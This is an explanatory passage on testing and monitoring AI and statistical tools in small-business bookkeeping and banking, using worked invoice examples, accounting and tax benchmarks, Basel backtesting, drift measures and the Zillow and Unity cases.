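The owner can use the ranking to decide which tool needs attention first, but not how much checking is worth paying for. A check is worth paying for when the losses it prevents exceed its cost. For a single invoice, the expected saving is the error rate times the loss from an error times the share of errors the reviewer catches.

The figures in this example are invented, and a real firm would have to estimate its own. Suppose the tool makes errors on 2% of invoices and an error costs $25 on average. With 900 invoices a month, the wholesaler can expect 18 errors and a loss of $450, or 50 cents per invoice. A bookkeeper who earns $40 an hour and spends one minute on each invoice costs 67 cents per check. Checking every invoice would therefore lose money even if the bookkeeper caught every error.

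The wholesaler could instead check only the 72 largest invoices. If these carry 60% of the total value, or $210,000, and the expected loss from errors on each invoice is proportional to its value, they also account for 60% of the expected loss.

| Invoices checked | Cost per month | Most it can save | Result at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | $600 | $450 | $150 loss |
| The 72 largest | $48 | $270 | $222 gain |
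| The other 828 | $552 | $180 | $372 loss |

The savings are upper limits because reviewers miss errors, but checking the 72 largest invoices would cover its $48 cost even if the bookkeeper prevented only about 18% of the losses on them.

The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that losses rise with invoice value. If each error costs $25 regardless of invoice size, perhaps because the main cost is the time spent correcting it, the 72 largest invoices account for only $36 of expected losses. Checking them would then cost $12 more than it could save. Sorting by size works for overpayments, which tend to grow with the bill, but works badly for errors such as a wrong tax code, which takes the same half-hour to fix on any invoice.

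Now suppose one error can cost $20,000. A fraudster might send a small invoice with new bank details for a regular supplier, and the tool might draft payments to the wrong account until the real supplier complains. A 1% monthly chance of this raises the expected monthly loss by $200, from $450 to $650. Checking all 900 invoices costs $600, so it now appears worthwhile.

But that compares a full check with no check. If the wholesaler already checks the 72 largest invoices and the false one is among the other 828, checking those 828 would cost $552 and save at most $380. The extra work would pay only if the $20,000 error were likely to happen more often than about once every four and a half years.

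A check aimed at the error itself is much cheaper. If ten suppliers a month appear to change their bank details and the bookkeeper spends five minutes phoning each one on a number already in the firm's records, the calls cost about $33 and could save up to $200. If the bookkeeper also keeps checking the 72 largest invoices, the firm would spend $81 a month in total. To guard against a possible $20,000 loss, the owner needs to work out how it could happen and put a check at that point, but does not have to check more of everything.

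An average also doesn't show whether a loss comes from one large error or many small ones. One $20,000 error costs as much as 800 errors of $25, but the firm has to find the money all at once. An owner who could not pay staff after such a loss might reasonably spend more on prevention than the expected loss alone justifies, for the same reason people buy insurance.

### Keeping the list current

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as the owner finishes it. It can miss AI added in software updates, as well as free chatbots that employees use without telling anyone. It might do harm if the owner takes it as proof that there is nothing else to check.

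State examiners may avoid part of this problem by asking about software in general. A bank that reports no AI could still have to produce its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026). An examiner can use these records to find AI that arrived in a routine update. They are less useful for finding tools that employees use without approval, so someone also has to ask the employees.

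The wholesaler could do something similar once a quarter. The owner would check the bank and card statements for software suppliers, read about each supplier's recent changes, and ask the bookkeeper and the buyer which tools they had used that week. If this took an hour each time, it would cost $160 a year at the same $40 an hour. Asking them matters most for free tools, which don't appear in the statements.

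Most updates would not need a new ranking, but a change in what a tool may do would. For example, an update to the invoice tool might let it release payments below $500 automatically. The 828 smaller invoices average about $169, so most of them, worth up to $140,000 a month, could be paid without the bookkeeper. The inventory would still list the bookkeeper as releasing every payment. To avoid this, the owner could ask the accounting software's supplier to keep new payment permissions off until someone at the firm turns them on, if the supplier allows it.

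Even a careful quarterly review will miss some changes. A vendor can replace the AI model behind a feature without changing anything the customer sees, so the tool's entry would still look accurate. The owner would probably notice only from the results, such as the bookkeeper suddenly having to correct twice as many invoices.

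## Testing a tool before relying on it

The Federal Reserve's guidance sets no pass mark for the validation a bank does before first using a model. A model that estimates a small business's chance of defaulting on a loan within a year can illustrate the validation steps.

### Validating a credit-default model

The developers begin by stating the model's purpose. For example, it might be to estimate the chance that a business borrowing up to $250,000 will default within 12 months, so that loan officers can decide whom to lend to. If someone later uses the model to price ten-year loans, the guidance recommends considering further analysis, because the original tests did not cover such loans.

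Reviewers then examine the data and assumptions. Suppose the developers built the model from 50,000 loans the bank made between 2017 and 2023. The data include no rejected applicants, so they don't show how those firms would have repaid. They also cover 2020 and 2021, when government aid kept many weak businesses going. The reviewers might accept both problems, but the bank needs to know about them.

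The reviewers also check that the program follows its design. In *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) planted faults in an invented credit model to see whether tests would catch them. In one version, a weight of +0.7 replaced the correct −0.4, so an applicant who should have scored 536 scored 561. The cutoff was 550, so the model approved someone it should have declined. In another version, applicants exactly on a boundary fell into the wrong group, which understated their chance of default by 4.6 percentage points. The model still declined them, so a test that compared only approvals and refusals would have missed the fault.

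The next tests use loans that were not used to build the model. For an out-of-sample test, the developers might build the model on 40,000 of the loans and test it on the other 10,000. For an out-of-time test, they would use loans from 2024. A model can pass the out-of-sample test and fail the out-of-time test, because the 10,000 loans come from the same years as the other 40,000 and were subject to the same economic conditions. If the model predicts a 2% chance of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, about 20 of them should default. In one of the faults that Ahmadi Achachlouei planted, a group of borrowers had 45 defaults when 20 were expected, although the developer had described the model's accuracy as acceptable.

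The bank also compares the model with a simpler rival, such as a rule that ranks applicants by missed payments. If the fifth of applicants that the model rates riskiest accounts for 62 of every 100 defaults, and the rule's riskiest fifth accounts for 60, the bank gains little from the model's extra complexity. The bank can also run the model's calculation in a second program. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 trading strategies through five programs that simulate past trades. The programs' results matched exactly when trading was free, but total returns differed by up to 3.71% once the simulations included trading costs. One program divided the user's commission rate by 100, a fault that is hard to notice without another program's result for comparison.

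Finally, the validators record the model's limits, such as being unreliable for firms less than two years old. If the bank urgently needs the model before they finish, the guidance suggests telling the people who rely on it about its limits, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, the bank might use it only for loans under $50,000 and have an officer make each decision. The agencies accept that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

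### Why generative AI is harder to test

The default model gives the same estimate every time it receives the same data. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so one correct answer does not guarantee that it will answer correctly when asked again. Garcia-Lorite and Merino work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa. Their paper, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), proposes asking the same question many times and recording how often each answer comes up.

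Researchers asked a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to rate a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 a year (40% of income) and no missed payments. The prompt included the rating rules, under which debt payments between 30% and 50% of income meant medium risk. They worded the question five ways, with 100 runs at each of three levels of randomness. The facts and rules stayed the same, but the answers depended strongly on the wording, and the wrong answers rated the borrower as high risk. Asking the model to review the debt ratio did not fix the problem, and some changes of wording made it worse.

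Some answers began with "High risk" but gave the correct rating a few lines later. If the researchers counted the whole answer, the rating with that wording was right every time. But software that read only the first line would have recorded the wrong rating. A firm should therefore test the output in the form that the next program or person will use.

To measure the distance between two wordings, Garcia-Lorite and Merino add up the differences in how often each answer appears and halve the total. If one wording gives "medium" 90 times in 100 and "high" 10 times, and another gives 70 and 30, the distance is 0.2. They can also attach a cost to each wrong answer. If 10% of answers are wrongly "high" and each costs the bank $500 in lost business, the expected loss is $50 per borrower. The method needs only the answers, so a bank can use it on a product whose workings the seller keeps secret.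 However, finding rare answers takes many runs. In a test that asked for the best music album under one set of conditions, 50 runs produced 7 different answers and 300 runs produced 11. The borrower test covered one borrower and one model, so it is better evidence for the method than for how often chatbots misjudge loans.

Some tasks, such as writing a tax memo or summarizing a contract, may have no single right answer. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), a test on US corporate tax questions, handles this by grading answers against checklists written by tax professionals, which average about 24 items per question. An answer that misses a compulsory item, such as the governing section of the tax code, scores zero. However, an AI model does the grading, and it could make mistakes.

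Models learn from large amounts of text, which may include a published test and its answers, so a high score could come partly from memory. Vals AI keeps its 193 scored questions private for this reason. *FinBalance* (2026), a test of bookkeeping from several documents, includes a program that generates new cases.

### Measuring what an AI validator adds

Some banks may also want AI agents to help validate their other models. In a November 2026 paper, Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a way to measure whether an agent contributes anything. The bank first automates its ordinary tests without a language model. It then adds an agent for one task and credits the agent only with faults that the automated tests did not report.

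The trial used six versions of the invented credit model, containing five faults in all. The automatic tests reported three of them. No AI agent took part. The paper instead scored five scripted behaviours, one ideal and four flawed:

| Scripted behaviour | Faults reported, of 5 | Faults the automatic tests missed, of 2 | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reviewer | 5 | 2 | No false alarms |
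| Repeats what the automatic tests reported | 3 | 0 | No false alarms |
| Asks for more evidence on every case | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary requests |
| Reports harmless differences as faults | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms out of 14 |
| Believes the developer's notes | 3 | 0 | Accepted all 3 false statements |

A simple count of faults would give each of the four flawed behaviours three out of five, even though they added nothing. In the paper, moving one more check into the automatic tests raised the score of the behaviour that only repeated those tests' findings to four, although the behaviour had not changed. A vendor could inflate its AI's results in the same way by comparing it with a slow manual process and crediting it with everything that ordinary software could have found.

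The paper also calculates how much staff time an agent would have to save to justify its cost. With a fixed cost of $100,000, another $100 per review and staff at $150 an hour, a bank doing 20 reviews would need to save more than 34 hours on each. A bank doing 50 would need to save more than 14. These figures are assumptions, and it is unknown whether any real agent would save that much time. The paper also reports that earlier versions of its trial passed all of their built-in checks, up to 62, despite containing faults that made the results misleading.

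### How accurate the leading systems are

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) found that the best models correctly calculated less than a third of a simplified set of US federal tax returns. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, October 2026) used returns from the same benchmark, and the best model got 66% right. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* makes the task more realistic by withholding facts that the AI must request from a simulated taxpayer.

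Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests financial analysis with questions about public companies' filings. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests accounting with 160 tasks set in invented companies that have their own accounting systems, spreadsheets and PDFs. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) also tests accounting, with 101 shorter tasks.

| Work tested | Date | Leading scores | What the score measures |
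|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tax returns (Han and colleagues) | October 2026 | GPT-6 66%, Claude Opus 5.5 64%, Claude Fable 5.1 48% | Returns fully correct, with web search |
| Personal tax returns with missing facts (Columbia DAPLab) | Undated, 2025 tax year | Claude Opus 5.5 64.0% | Returns with every checked field correct |
| Corporate tax questions (Vals AI) | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 49.2%, Claude Opus 5 45.6% | Answers that passed every check |
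| Financial analysis (Vals AI) | June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash 57.9%, Claude Fable 5 56.3% | Partial credit |
| Accounting in company files (Benchek and colleagues) | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 56.4%, Muse Spark 1.1 52.6% | Average score on experts' criteria |
| Short accounting tasks (DualEntry) | October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon 91.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 78.2% | Tasks passed in at least two of three runs |

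A tool's score depends heavily on the scoring rule. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.6% on the corporate tax questions with partial credit, but fewer than half of its answers passed every check. In the Columbia test, it got the final outcome right on 81.8% of returns, while the best model got every checked field right on 64.0%. An owner filing a tax return needs to know how often the tool gets everything right, but a partly correct answer can still be useful as a first draft for an accountant.

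The two accounting tests differ mainly in how much the AI has to find for itself. In a typical DualEntry task, the model is told that the firm paid Staples $450 and has to choose the account. In the company files, the model has to work out which documents matter, and this seems to be a common weakness. *FinBalance* tested six models and found that, in one set of cases, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Telling the models to cite more carefully made almost no difference. The wholesaler's invoice tool both codes invoices and matches them to orders, so the owner should not expect a good score on coding to carry over to matching.

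Accuracy also varies within each test. In the Columbia test, Claude Opus 5.5 got the medical and dental deduction wrong at 5.2 times its average error rate. The best scores for financial modelling in Finance Agent v2 were in the low 20s, although stronger models have come out since June. DualEntry found that Grok 4.7 passed 88.1% of tasks in at least two of three runs, but only 74.3% in all three. Asking a second chatbot may not help much. On one of Vals AI's public tax questions, 11 of 18 models failed the same compulsory check.

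Han and colleagues got their best results by having the AI write a program instead of filling in each return. Such a program gives the same answer every time, which makes it much easier to test than a chatbot. Their system turns every line of a tax form into a small function, runs the program on returns with known answers and rewrites any function that gives a wrong value. When the researchers tested the finished program on different returns, the GPT-6 version got all of them right. The advantage depended on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5, the program got 85% right, while a plainer method of correcting errors reached 95%. The paper reports 51 test returns, but a single run on 51 returns can't produce a score of 95%, so the methods may not have been tested on the same set.

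None of these tests covers the software the wholesaler uses, which may run a cheaper model with the vendor's own instructions. DualEntry also sells accounting software, so it has an interest in how people see AI bookkeeping. Published scores can help an owner decide what to try, but the firm needs to test the tool on its own invoices to find out how often it gets them wrong.

### A test on 300 invoices

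The wholesaler could run its tool on 300 past invoices whose correct codes the firm knows and count how many the tool gets wrong. Checking them at a minute each would take the bookkeeper five hours and cost $200. The test should use invoices that the software has not already learned from. If the vendor allows it, the firm could load its records up to the end of March and test the tool on April's invoices, much as a bank tests a default model on later loans. An invoice that the tool fails to read should count as an error, because leaving it out would overstate the tool's accuracy.

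Even if the tool makes no errors in the test, its true error rate could still be above zero. A tool that is wrong once in 200 invoices has about a 22% chance of processing 300 without a mistake. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n invoices is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 invoices, the limit is about 1%.

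| Invoices tested without an error | True error rate is probably below | Errors this would mean in 900 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 199 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 44 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 27 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |

The same arithmetic applies to published tests. Three models in DualEntry's benchmark got all 13 transaction-coding tasks right, but with so few tasks, their true error rates could be as high as 21%. A tool that got 51 out of 51 tax returns right could still have an error rate of nearly 6%.

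The rule assumes the cases are independent. If the 300 invoices come from 60 suppliers and the tool treats every invoice from the same supplier alike, the firm has effectively tested closer to 60 cases, and the limit rises to about 5%. The firm can reduce this problem without testing more invoices by choosing them from as many suppliers as possible.

Suppose the tool makes six errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the 95% range runs from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. In a month of 900 invoices, that means 6 to 39 errors, which at $25 each would cost about $160 to $970. Checking every invoice costs $600 a month, which breaks even at an error rate of 2.7%, so the owner can't tell from this test whether checking would save money. Testing 1,200 invoices and finding 24 errors would narrow the range to about 1.3% to 3.0%, which still includes 2.7%. The owner would learn more by looking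 at what the six errors were, since six wrong tax codes and six overpayments need different checks.

A random sample also contains few large invoices. The 72 largest each month account for 60% of the value, but a random sample of 300 would include only about 24 of them. If the tool got all 24 right, its error rate on large invoices could still be as high as 12%. The firm could instead test 150 large invoices, about two months' worth, and 150 others.

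It would then have to weight the results. Suppose the tool makes five errors on the large invoices and one on the others. Six errors in 300 is 2%, but this overstates the usual error rate because large invoices make up half of the sample and only 8% of a normal month. Applying each group's error rate to its usual number of invoices gives about eight errors a month, or 0.9% of invoices. Those errors would affect a larger share of the total value, about $7,900 a month or 2.3%.

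The firm should also add extra unusual invoices to the test, such as credit notes, bills in foreign currency and first invoices from new suppliers, and report the results for these separately. For rare dangers, the bookkeeper can make up examples, such as a bill for 100 cases when only 90 arrived, or a regular supplier's invoice with a different bank account. As in Ahmadi Achachlouei's trial, the test should include harmless differences too, such as a supplier's new logo, because otherwise a tool that raised a warning on every invoice would appear perfect.

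The other tools have fewer cases to test. The owner could give the cash forecast only the records up to March and compare its predicted June balance with the actual one, but a year contains only four separate 13-week periods. For the chatbot, the owner could collect 20 questions that the firm's accountant has already answered and ask each one five times in different words. Even if all 100 answers were right, they would cover only 20 questions, and the chatbot could still be wrong on up to 14% of similar ones.

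### Wrong records and hidden designs

A test on past invoices depends on the past codes being right. Suppose the bookkeeper miscoded nine of the 300, perhaps by entering shelf repairs as goods for resale. If the tool has learned to make the same mistakes, it will match all 300 codes and appear to make no errors, although its true error rate is 3%. A tool that coded every invoice correctly would appear to make nine errors.

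Errors in past records may be common. Digits, which sells accounting software, compared its own product, 13 general AI models and outsourced accountants on the same 2,000 transactions, and an independent panel of accountants scored the results. Digits' product came first with 97.8%, and the best general model was 17 percentage points behind on a single attempt and 11 behind at its best. Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark* reports that general models had overtaken the accountants, which would put the accountants below about 87%. This may overstate the errors in the wholesaler's records, because Digits ran the comparison itself and a firm's own bookkeeper probably knows more about its purchases than an outside accountant does. But even at half the accountants' error rate, 300 invoices would contain about 20 mistakes, far too many for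 a test meant to detect a rate of 1%.

The bookkeeper should recheck every invoice where the tool and the records disagree. This will not find mistakes that the tool and the records share, so an accountant could also code 60 of the matching invoices without seeing the earlier answers. If the accountant agreed with all 60, shared mistakes would probably affect fewer than 5% of the matches.

A small firm can easily test a tool on known cases, because it already has the invoices and the arithmetic is simple. Reviewing the tool's design is mostly impractical, since even with the vendor's code, an owner would find no short formula to check in a large language model. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept that, for some models, comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of the theory. The wholesaler could compare its tool with a rule that gives each invoice the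 code used for that supplier's previous invoice. If the rule gets 282 of the 300 right and the tool gets 294, the tool would prevent about 36 errors a month, worth $900 at $25 each. If both get 294, the firm could use the rule for coding and avoid having to test an AI tool.

Without a design review, the owner has little basis for predicting how the tool will handle something new. A bank's reviewer who knows that a model ignores currency can expect trouble with the first invoice in euros, but the wholesaler will find out only if its test includes one. The wholesaler could still restrict early use, as banks do. For the first month, the tool could suggest codes while the bookkeeper prepares all payments by hand, and the bookkeeper could continue to do so for longer with any type of invoice that the test didn't include.

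## Checking results once a tool is in use

A tool that passes its test in April may be wrong far more often by October. Suppliers redesign their invoices, customers start to pay later, and a vendor can change the software without telling anyone. Banks look for this kind of drift through outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, which together form a loop:

1. Record the tool's output, with the date, before anyone corrects it.
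2. Wait for the real outcome.
3. Compare the two.
4. Apply a threshold chosen in advance.
5. If the results cross it, adjust the tool or stop using it.

Recording a tool's output is easy to skip. Forecasting software may replace last week's forecast with this week's, and a bookkeeper who corrects the code a tool assigned to an invoice before posting it may leave no trace of the mistake. The owner would then have nothing to compare with the outcome.

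The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies let each bank set its own thresholds. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, and 3% do. The bank could apply an overlay (a manual correction to the output) by multiplying every estimate by 1.5. It could also recalibrate the model by re-estimating its parameters from newer loans, or build a new one. How often the bank checks depends on the kind of model, how soon new data arrive and how important the result is. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, add that periodic reviews rely on a model staying the same between them, but a supplier's upgrade can change it.

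### The Basel test for trading-loss models

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, applies a precise version of this loop to value-at-risk models. Each day the model produces a loss limit that the bank should stay within 99% of the time. An accurate model should therefore have about 2.5 breaches, or days when the loss exceeds the limit, in 250 trading days, which is roughly a year. The Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the count into three zones. The current text calls the middle zone amber, though many bankers know it as yellow.

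| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if losses stay within the limit on only 97% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89% | 13% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 22% |

The multiplier determines how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses. On a risk measure of $100 million, a fifth breach raises the requirement from $150 million to $170 million. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may ban the model. The bank must document and explain every breach, and a day with missing data counts as a breach.

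The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. A cutoff of five breaches would wrongly reject an accurate model 10.8% of the time and miss 12.8% of models whose true coverage is 97%, which have three times as many breaches as they should. Raising the cutoff to seven breaches reduces false rejections to 1.4% but misses 37.5% of the 97% models. No single cutoff keeps both errors low, so a result in the amber zone is a reason for the supervisor to ask for more information before acting.

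The test reveals large faults quickly. If a mistake like JPMorgan's halved the whole loss limit, and daily results followed a bell curve, the bank would breach the limit on about 12% of days, and the tenth breach would come after about four months. But the test counts only the number of breaches, not their size. With a limit of $10 million, a loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $60 million each count once.

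Banks also have to account for trades made after the model produces its estimate. The model estimates losses on the positions held the evening before, but a trader may buy and sell during the day. The bank therefore counts breaches twice, once using the actual result and once using the result if nobody had traded, and reports the higher count. The wholesaler has a similar problem if its owner buys a van in week five. The cash balance will miss the forecast because of a purchase that could not have been in the tool's data.

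### Checking what goes into a model

Outcomes can take months to arrive, so banks also monitor the inputs. The population stability index compares the share of cases now in each band, a, with the expected share, e, usually taken from the data used to build the original model. The bank calculates (a − e) × ln(a/e) for each band, where ln is the natural logarithm, and adds up the results. The two factors always have the same sign, so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another.

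Here is the calculation for a bank whose loan applicants have become riskier:

| Credit score | Expected share (e) | Share now (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.288 | 0.043 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.120 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 is a reason to investigate, and anything higher is a major shift. The index here is 0.12, which is high enough to investigate. More than half of it comes from the low-score band, whose share has doubled.

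The index can't show whether the model has become less accurate. If more weak borrowers apply, the index rises, but the model's estimates may still be right if it handles such borrowers well. If a recession doubles defaults while the mix of applicants stays the same, the index stays at zero.

The index also needs enough cases. Even when nothing has changed, chance produces an average index of roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of new cases. With ten bands and 60 invoices, that is 0.15, enough to start an investigation for no reason. With all 900 invoices, it is 0.01. The wholesaler could use them all because a spreadsheet can count invoices by size without anyone opening them. For the cash forecast, it could sort unpaid customer invoices by age. If the share more than 60 days old rose from 10% to 20%, the owner would have a warning before the cash ran short.

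### How much accuracy can change

In *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, Uddin (2026) measured drift on a public set of 590,540 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a random fraudulent transaction a higher risk score than a random legitimate one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

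Uddin tested the models out of sample, using a random split, and out of time, training them on the earliest 75% of transactions and scoring the latest 25%. The models included an LSTM (a neural network that reads events in order) and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees).

| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, later transactions |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.9205 | 0.8579 |
| XGBoost | 0.9021 | 0.9004 |
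| The two combined | 0.9289 | 0.8898 |

The share of pairs the LSTM ranked in the wrong order rose from about 8% to 14%, even though its fall looks small. A bank that used the random-split test to choose between the two single models would have picked the one that did worse on later data. Drift may not explain all of the fall, because a random split can put purchases from the same card in both the training and test sets, which makes the first test too easy. The models also never ran in a live bank.

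Uddin proposes calculating the LSTM's AUC every month and retraining the model if the AUC stays below 0.85 for two months in a row. That threshold came from the LSTM's AUC after the decline in the study. But that AUC was 0.8579, which is above the threshold, so the decline would not have triggered retraining. A bank worried about a fall of this size would need to set the threshold closer to the original score and accept more false alarms.

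### Sixty invoices a month

The wholesaler's bookkeeper could check the tool's original codes on 60 randomly chosen invoices a month. At a minute each, this costs $40 a month. The firm also needs to decide how many errors should raise an alarm. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance of exactly k errors is C(60, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k invoices from 60. Adding up the chances for four or more errors gives about 3% when p is 2%, and 49% when p is 6%.

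An alarm set at four errors would therefore go off falsely about once every two and a half years. If the error rate tripled, the alarm would have about a 50% chance of going off each month, so the firm would wait about two months on average to detect the change. Until then, the tool would make 36 extra errors a month, costing $900 a month at $25 each.

| Monthly rule | False alarms at a 2% error rate | Months in which it catches a 6% rate |
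|---|---|---|
| Check 60, alarm at 3 errors | 12% | 71% |
| Check 60, alarm at 4 errors | 3% | 49% |
| Check 60, alarm at 5 errors | 1% | 29% |
| Check 120, alarm at 6 errors | 3% | 73% |
| Check 60, alarm at 4; after exactly 3, check 60 more and alarm at 6 in total | 4% | 64% |

The last rule borrows the idea of an amber zone, with the bookkeeper checking the second batch only after finding exactly three errors. At a 2% error rate this happens in about 9% of months, so the second batch adds around $3.50 to the average monthly cost. This is probably the best of the five rules for a small firm, because it catches much more than the basic rule at almost the same cost.

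None of these rules is good at detecting small changes. If the error rate rose from 2% to 3%, the basic alarm would go off in only about 11% of months. The owner should also add up the results over a year. At the higher rate, 720 checked invoices would contain about 22 errors instead of 14.

After an alarm, the bookkeeper would look at the errors. If they all come from one supplier with a new invoice layout, the firm can code that supplier's invoices by hand until the tool learns the layout. If they began across all suppliers in the week of a software update, the owner should stop relying on the tool's codes and ask the vendor what changed.

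### Tracking a cash forecast

For the cash forecast, the owner can save a copy of the 13-week forecast and compare each week's receipts with it. Each week's error is the actual amount minus the forecast. Averaging the errors without their signs shows how far off the forecast is in a typical week, while the average with signs, called the bias, shows whether the tool tends to forecast too high or too low.

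| Weeks | Weekly errors, in thousands of dollars | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | +6, −9, +4, −3, −12, +5 | −9 |
| 7 to 13 | −8, −14, −6, −11, −15, −9, −19 | −82 |

In this invented quarter, the bias is −$7,000 a week, so after 13 weeks the firm has $91,000 less than the tool predicted. The average error might still seem tolerable, at about $9,300 a week, or 8% of typical weekly sales. If errors of the same size had been evenly split between high and low, they would have mostly cancelled out.

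The owner could base the threshold on how much cash the firm can afford to be without. With a threshold of $40,000 for the running shortfall, the alarm comes in week 10, three weeks before the shortfall reaches $91,000. The owner could then apply an overlay by subtracting about $10,000 a week from expected receipts, roughly the average shortfall in weeks 7 to 10. The overlay should be temporary, because if the tool's forecasts come to reflect customers' later payments, it would count the same delay twice.

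### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A weekly comparison works because customers pay within weeks. A bank with a 12-month default model has to wait a year to fully check its predictions, and it may make thousands of new loans in the meantime. The wholesaler might wait longer to learn that it used the wrong tax code, since the error may go unnoticed until a tax audit.

Some decisions leave no outcome to check, such as a bank's loan rejections. Similarly, if the wholesaler's stock tool orders too little and a product runs out, the sales file shows zero sales even if 40 customers asked for it. The tool may treat this as falling demand and order even less. The buyer can recover some of the missing data by recording requests the firm couldn't meet.

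Averages also hide rare, large losses. The false invoice that could cost the wholesaler $20,000 has a 1% chance of arriving each month. The firm has an 89% chance of getting through a year without one, and the risk estimated from that year's records would then be zero. If a false invoice did arrive, a random check of 60 invoices out of 900 would have only a 7% chance of including it, so the phone call to confirm new bank details is still worth making after years without a fraud.

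### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, an American property website, used an algorithm to help price the homes it bought, repaired and resold through Zillow Offers. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021). Zillow therefore had to wait months to see whether it had paid too much, and it kept buying while it waited. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

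On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about 25% of its staff. It wrote down its unsold homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it bought in that quarter, because it had paid more for homes in the quarter than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual filing, reports $407.9 million of such write-downs for 2021 and a pre-tax loss of $881.5 million in the segment that included the business. In Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021), Barton calls the error rate "far more volatile than we thought possible".

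Zillow did have a threshold, aiming to keep its average profit or loss per home within 2% either way. In August, on Zillow's *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), managers acknowledged that results were above that range, as they had been the quarter before, and said they expected results to return to normal as price growth slowed. In November, Zillow (2021) reported a swing from a second-quarter profit of 5.76% to an expected fourth-quarter loss of 5% to 7%.

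The August result was a warning that the price estimates were unreliable, even though it looked like good news. Zillow might have avoided some purchases in the last two months of the quarter if it had limited its buying until it could explain the gap. But adjusting the estimates to match the spring's profits could have made things worse by raising offers just before the market slowed.

Investors allege that purchasing managers added as much as 7% to the algorithm's price to buy more homes, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024). This remains an allegation, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027. If it is true, the algorithm was responsible for less of the loss than Barton's explanation suggests. A firm that lets staff change a model's output should record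 both the original and the changed number, so it can later tell which one was wrong.

An input check might also have helped. Bank of America data in a separate Fortune article (2021) show that year-over-year growth in sales of homes costing $250,000 to $500,000 slowed from 48% in May 2021 to about 3% by early November. A monthly check might have shown the slowdown during the summer, when few of the homes from that quarter had sold.

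Zillow also lacked outcomes for most of its offers, since only about 10% of serious sellers accepted. Sellers are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose every home is worth $300,000, and the algorithm offers $285,000 for half of them and $315,000 for the rest. The average offer is right, but if 80% of sellers accept the high offer and 20% accept the low one, the company overpays by an average of $9,000 per home it buys. Comparing refused offers with what those homes later sold for would show how accurate the algorithm was overall, while the purchases would show what its errors cost.

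When outcomes are slow to appear, the most reliable protection may be a limit on how many decisions a firm makes before it sees the results. If Zillow had bought no more than two homes for every one it sold, it would have bought about 6,060 in the third quarter, roughly 3,600 fewer than it did. At a loss of $31,000 per home, that would have saved roughly $110 million. The estimate is rough because a shortage of capacity for repairs and resales also held back Zillow's sales.

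### Unity's advertising data

Unity makes software for building video games and also sells advertising in them. One of its tools, Audience Pinpointer, uses machine learning to decide which players should see an ad. In May 2022, Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022) disclosed that a fault in its platform had made the tool less accurate and that bad data from a large customer had spoiled some of the tool's training data.

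Unity (2022) estimated the cost at about $110 million in 2022, with roughly $66 million in the second quarter, $33 million in the third and $11 million in the fourth. The estimate includes the time needed to rebuild the data and retrain the models, and delays to new products. It starts in the second quarter, so it seems to leave out revenue already lost in February and March. Unity also lowered its growth forecast for the year, which had been as high as 36%, to between 22% and 28%.

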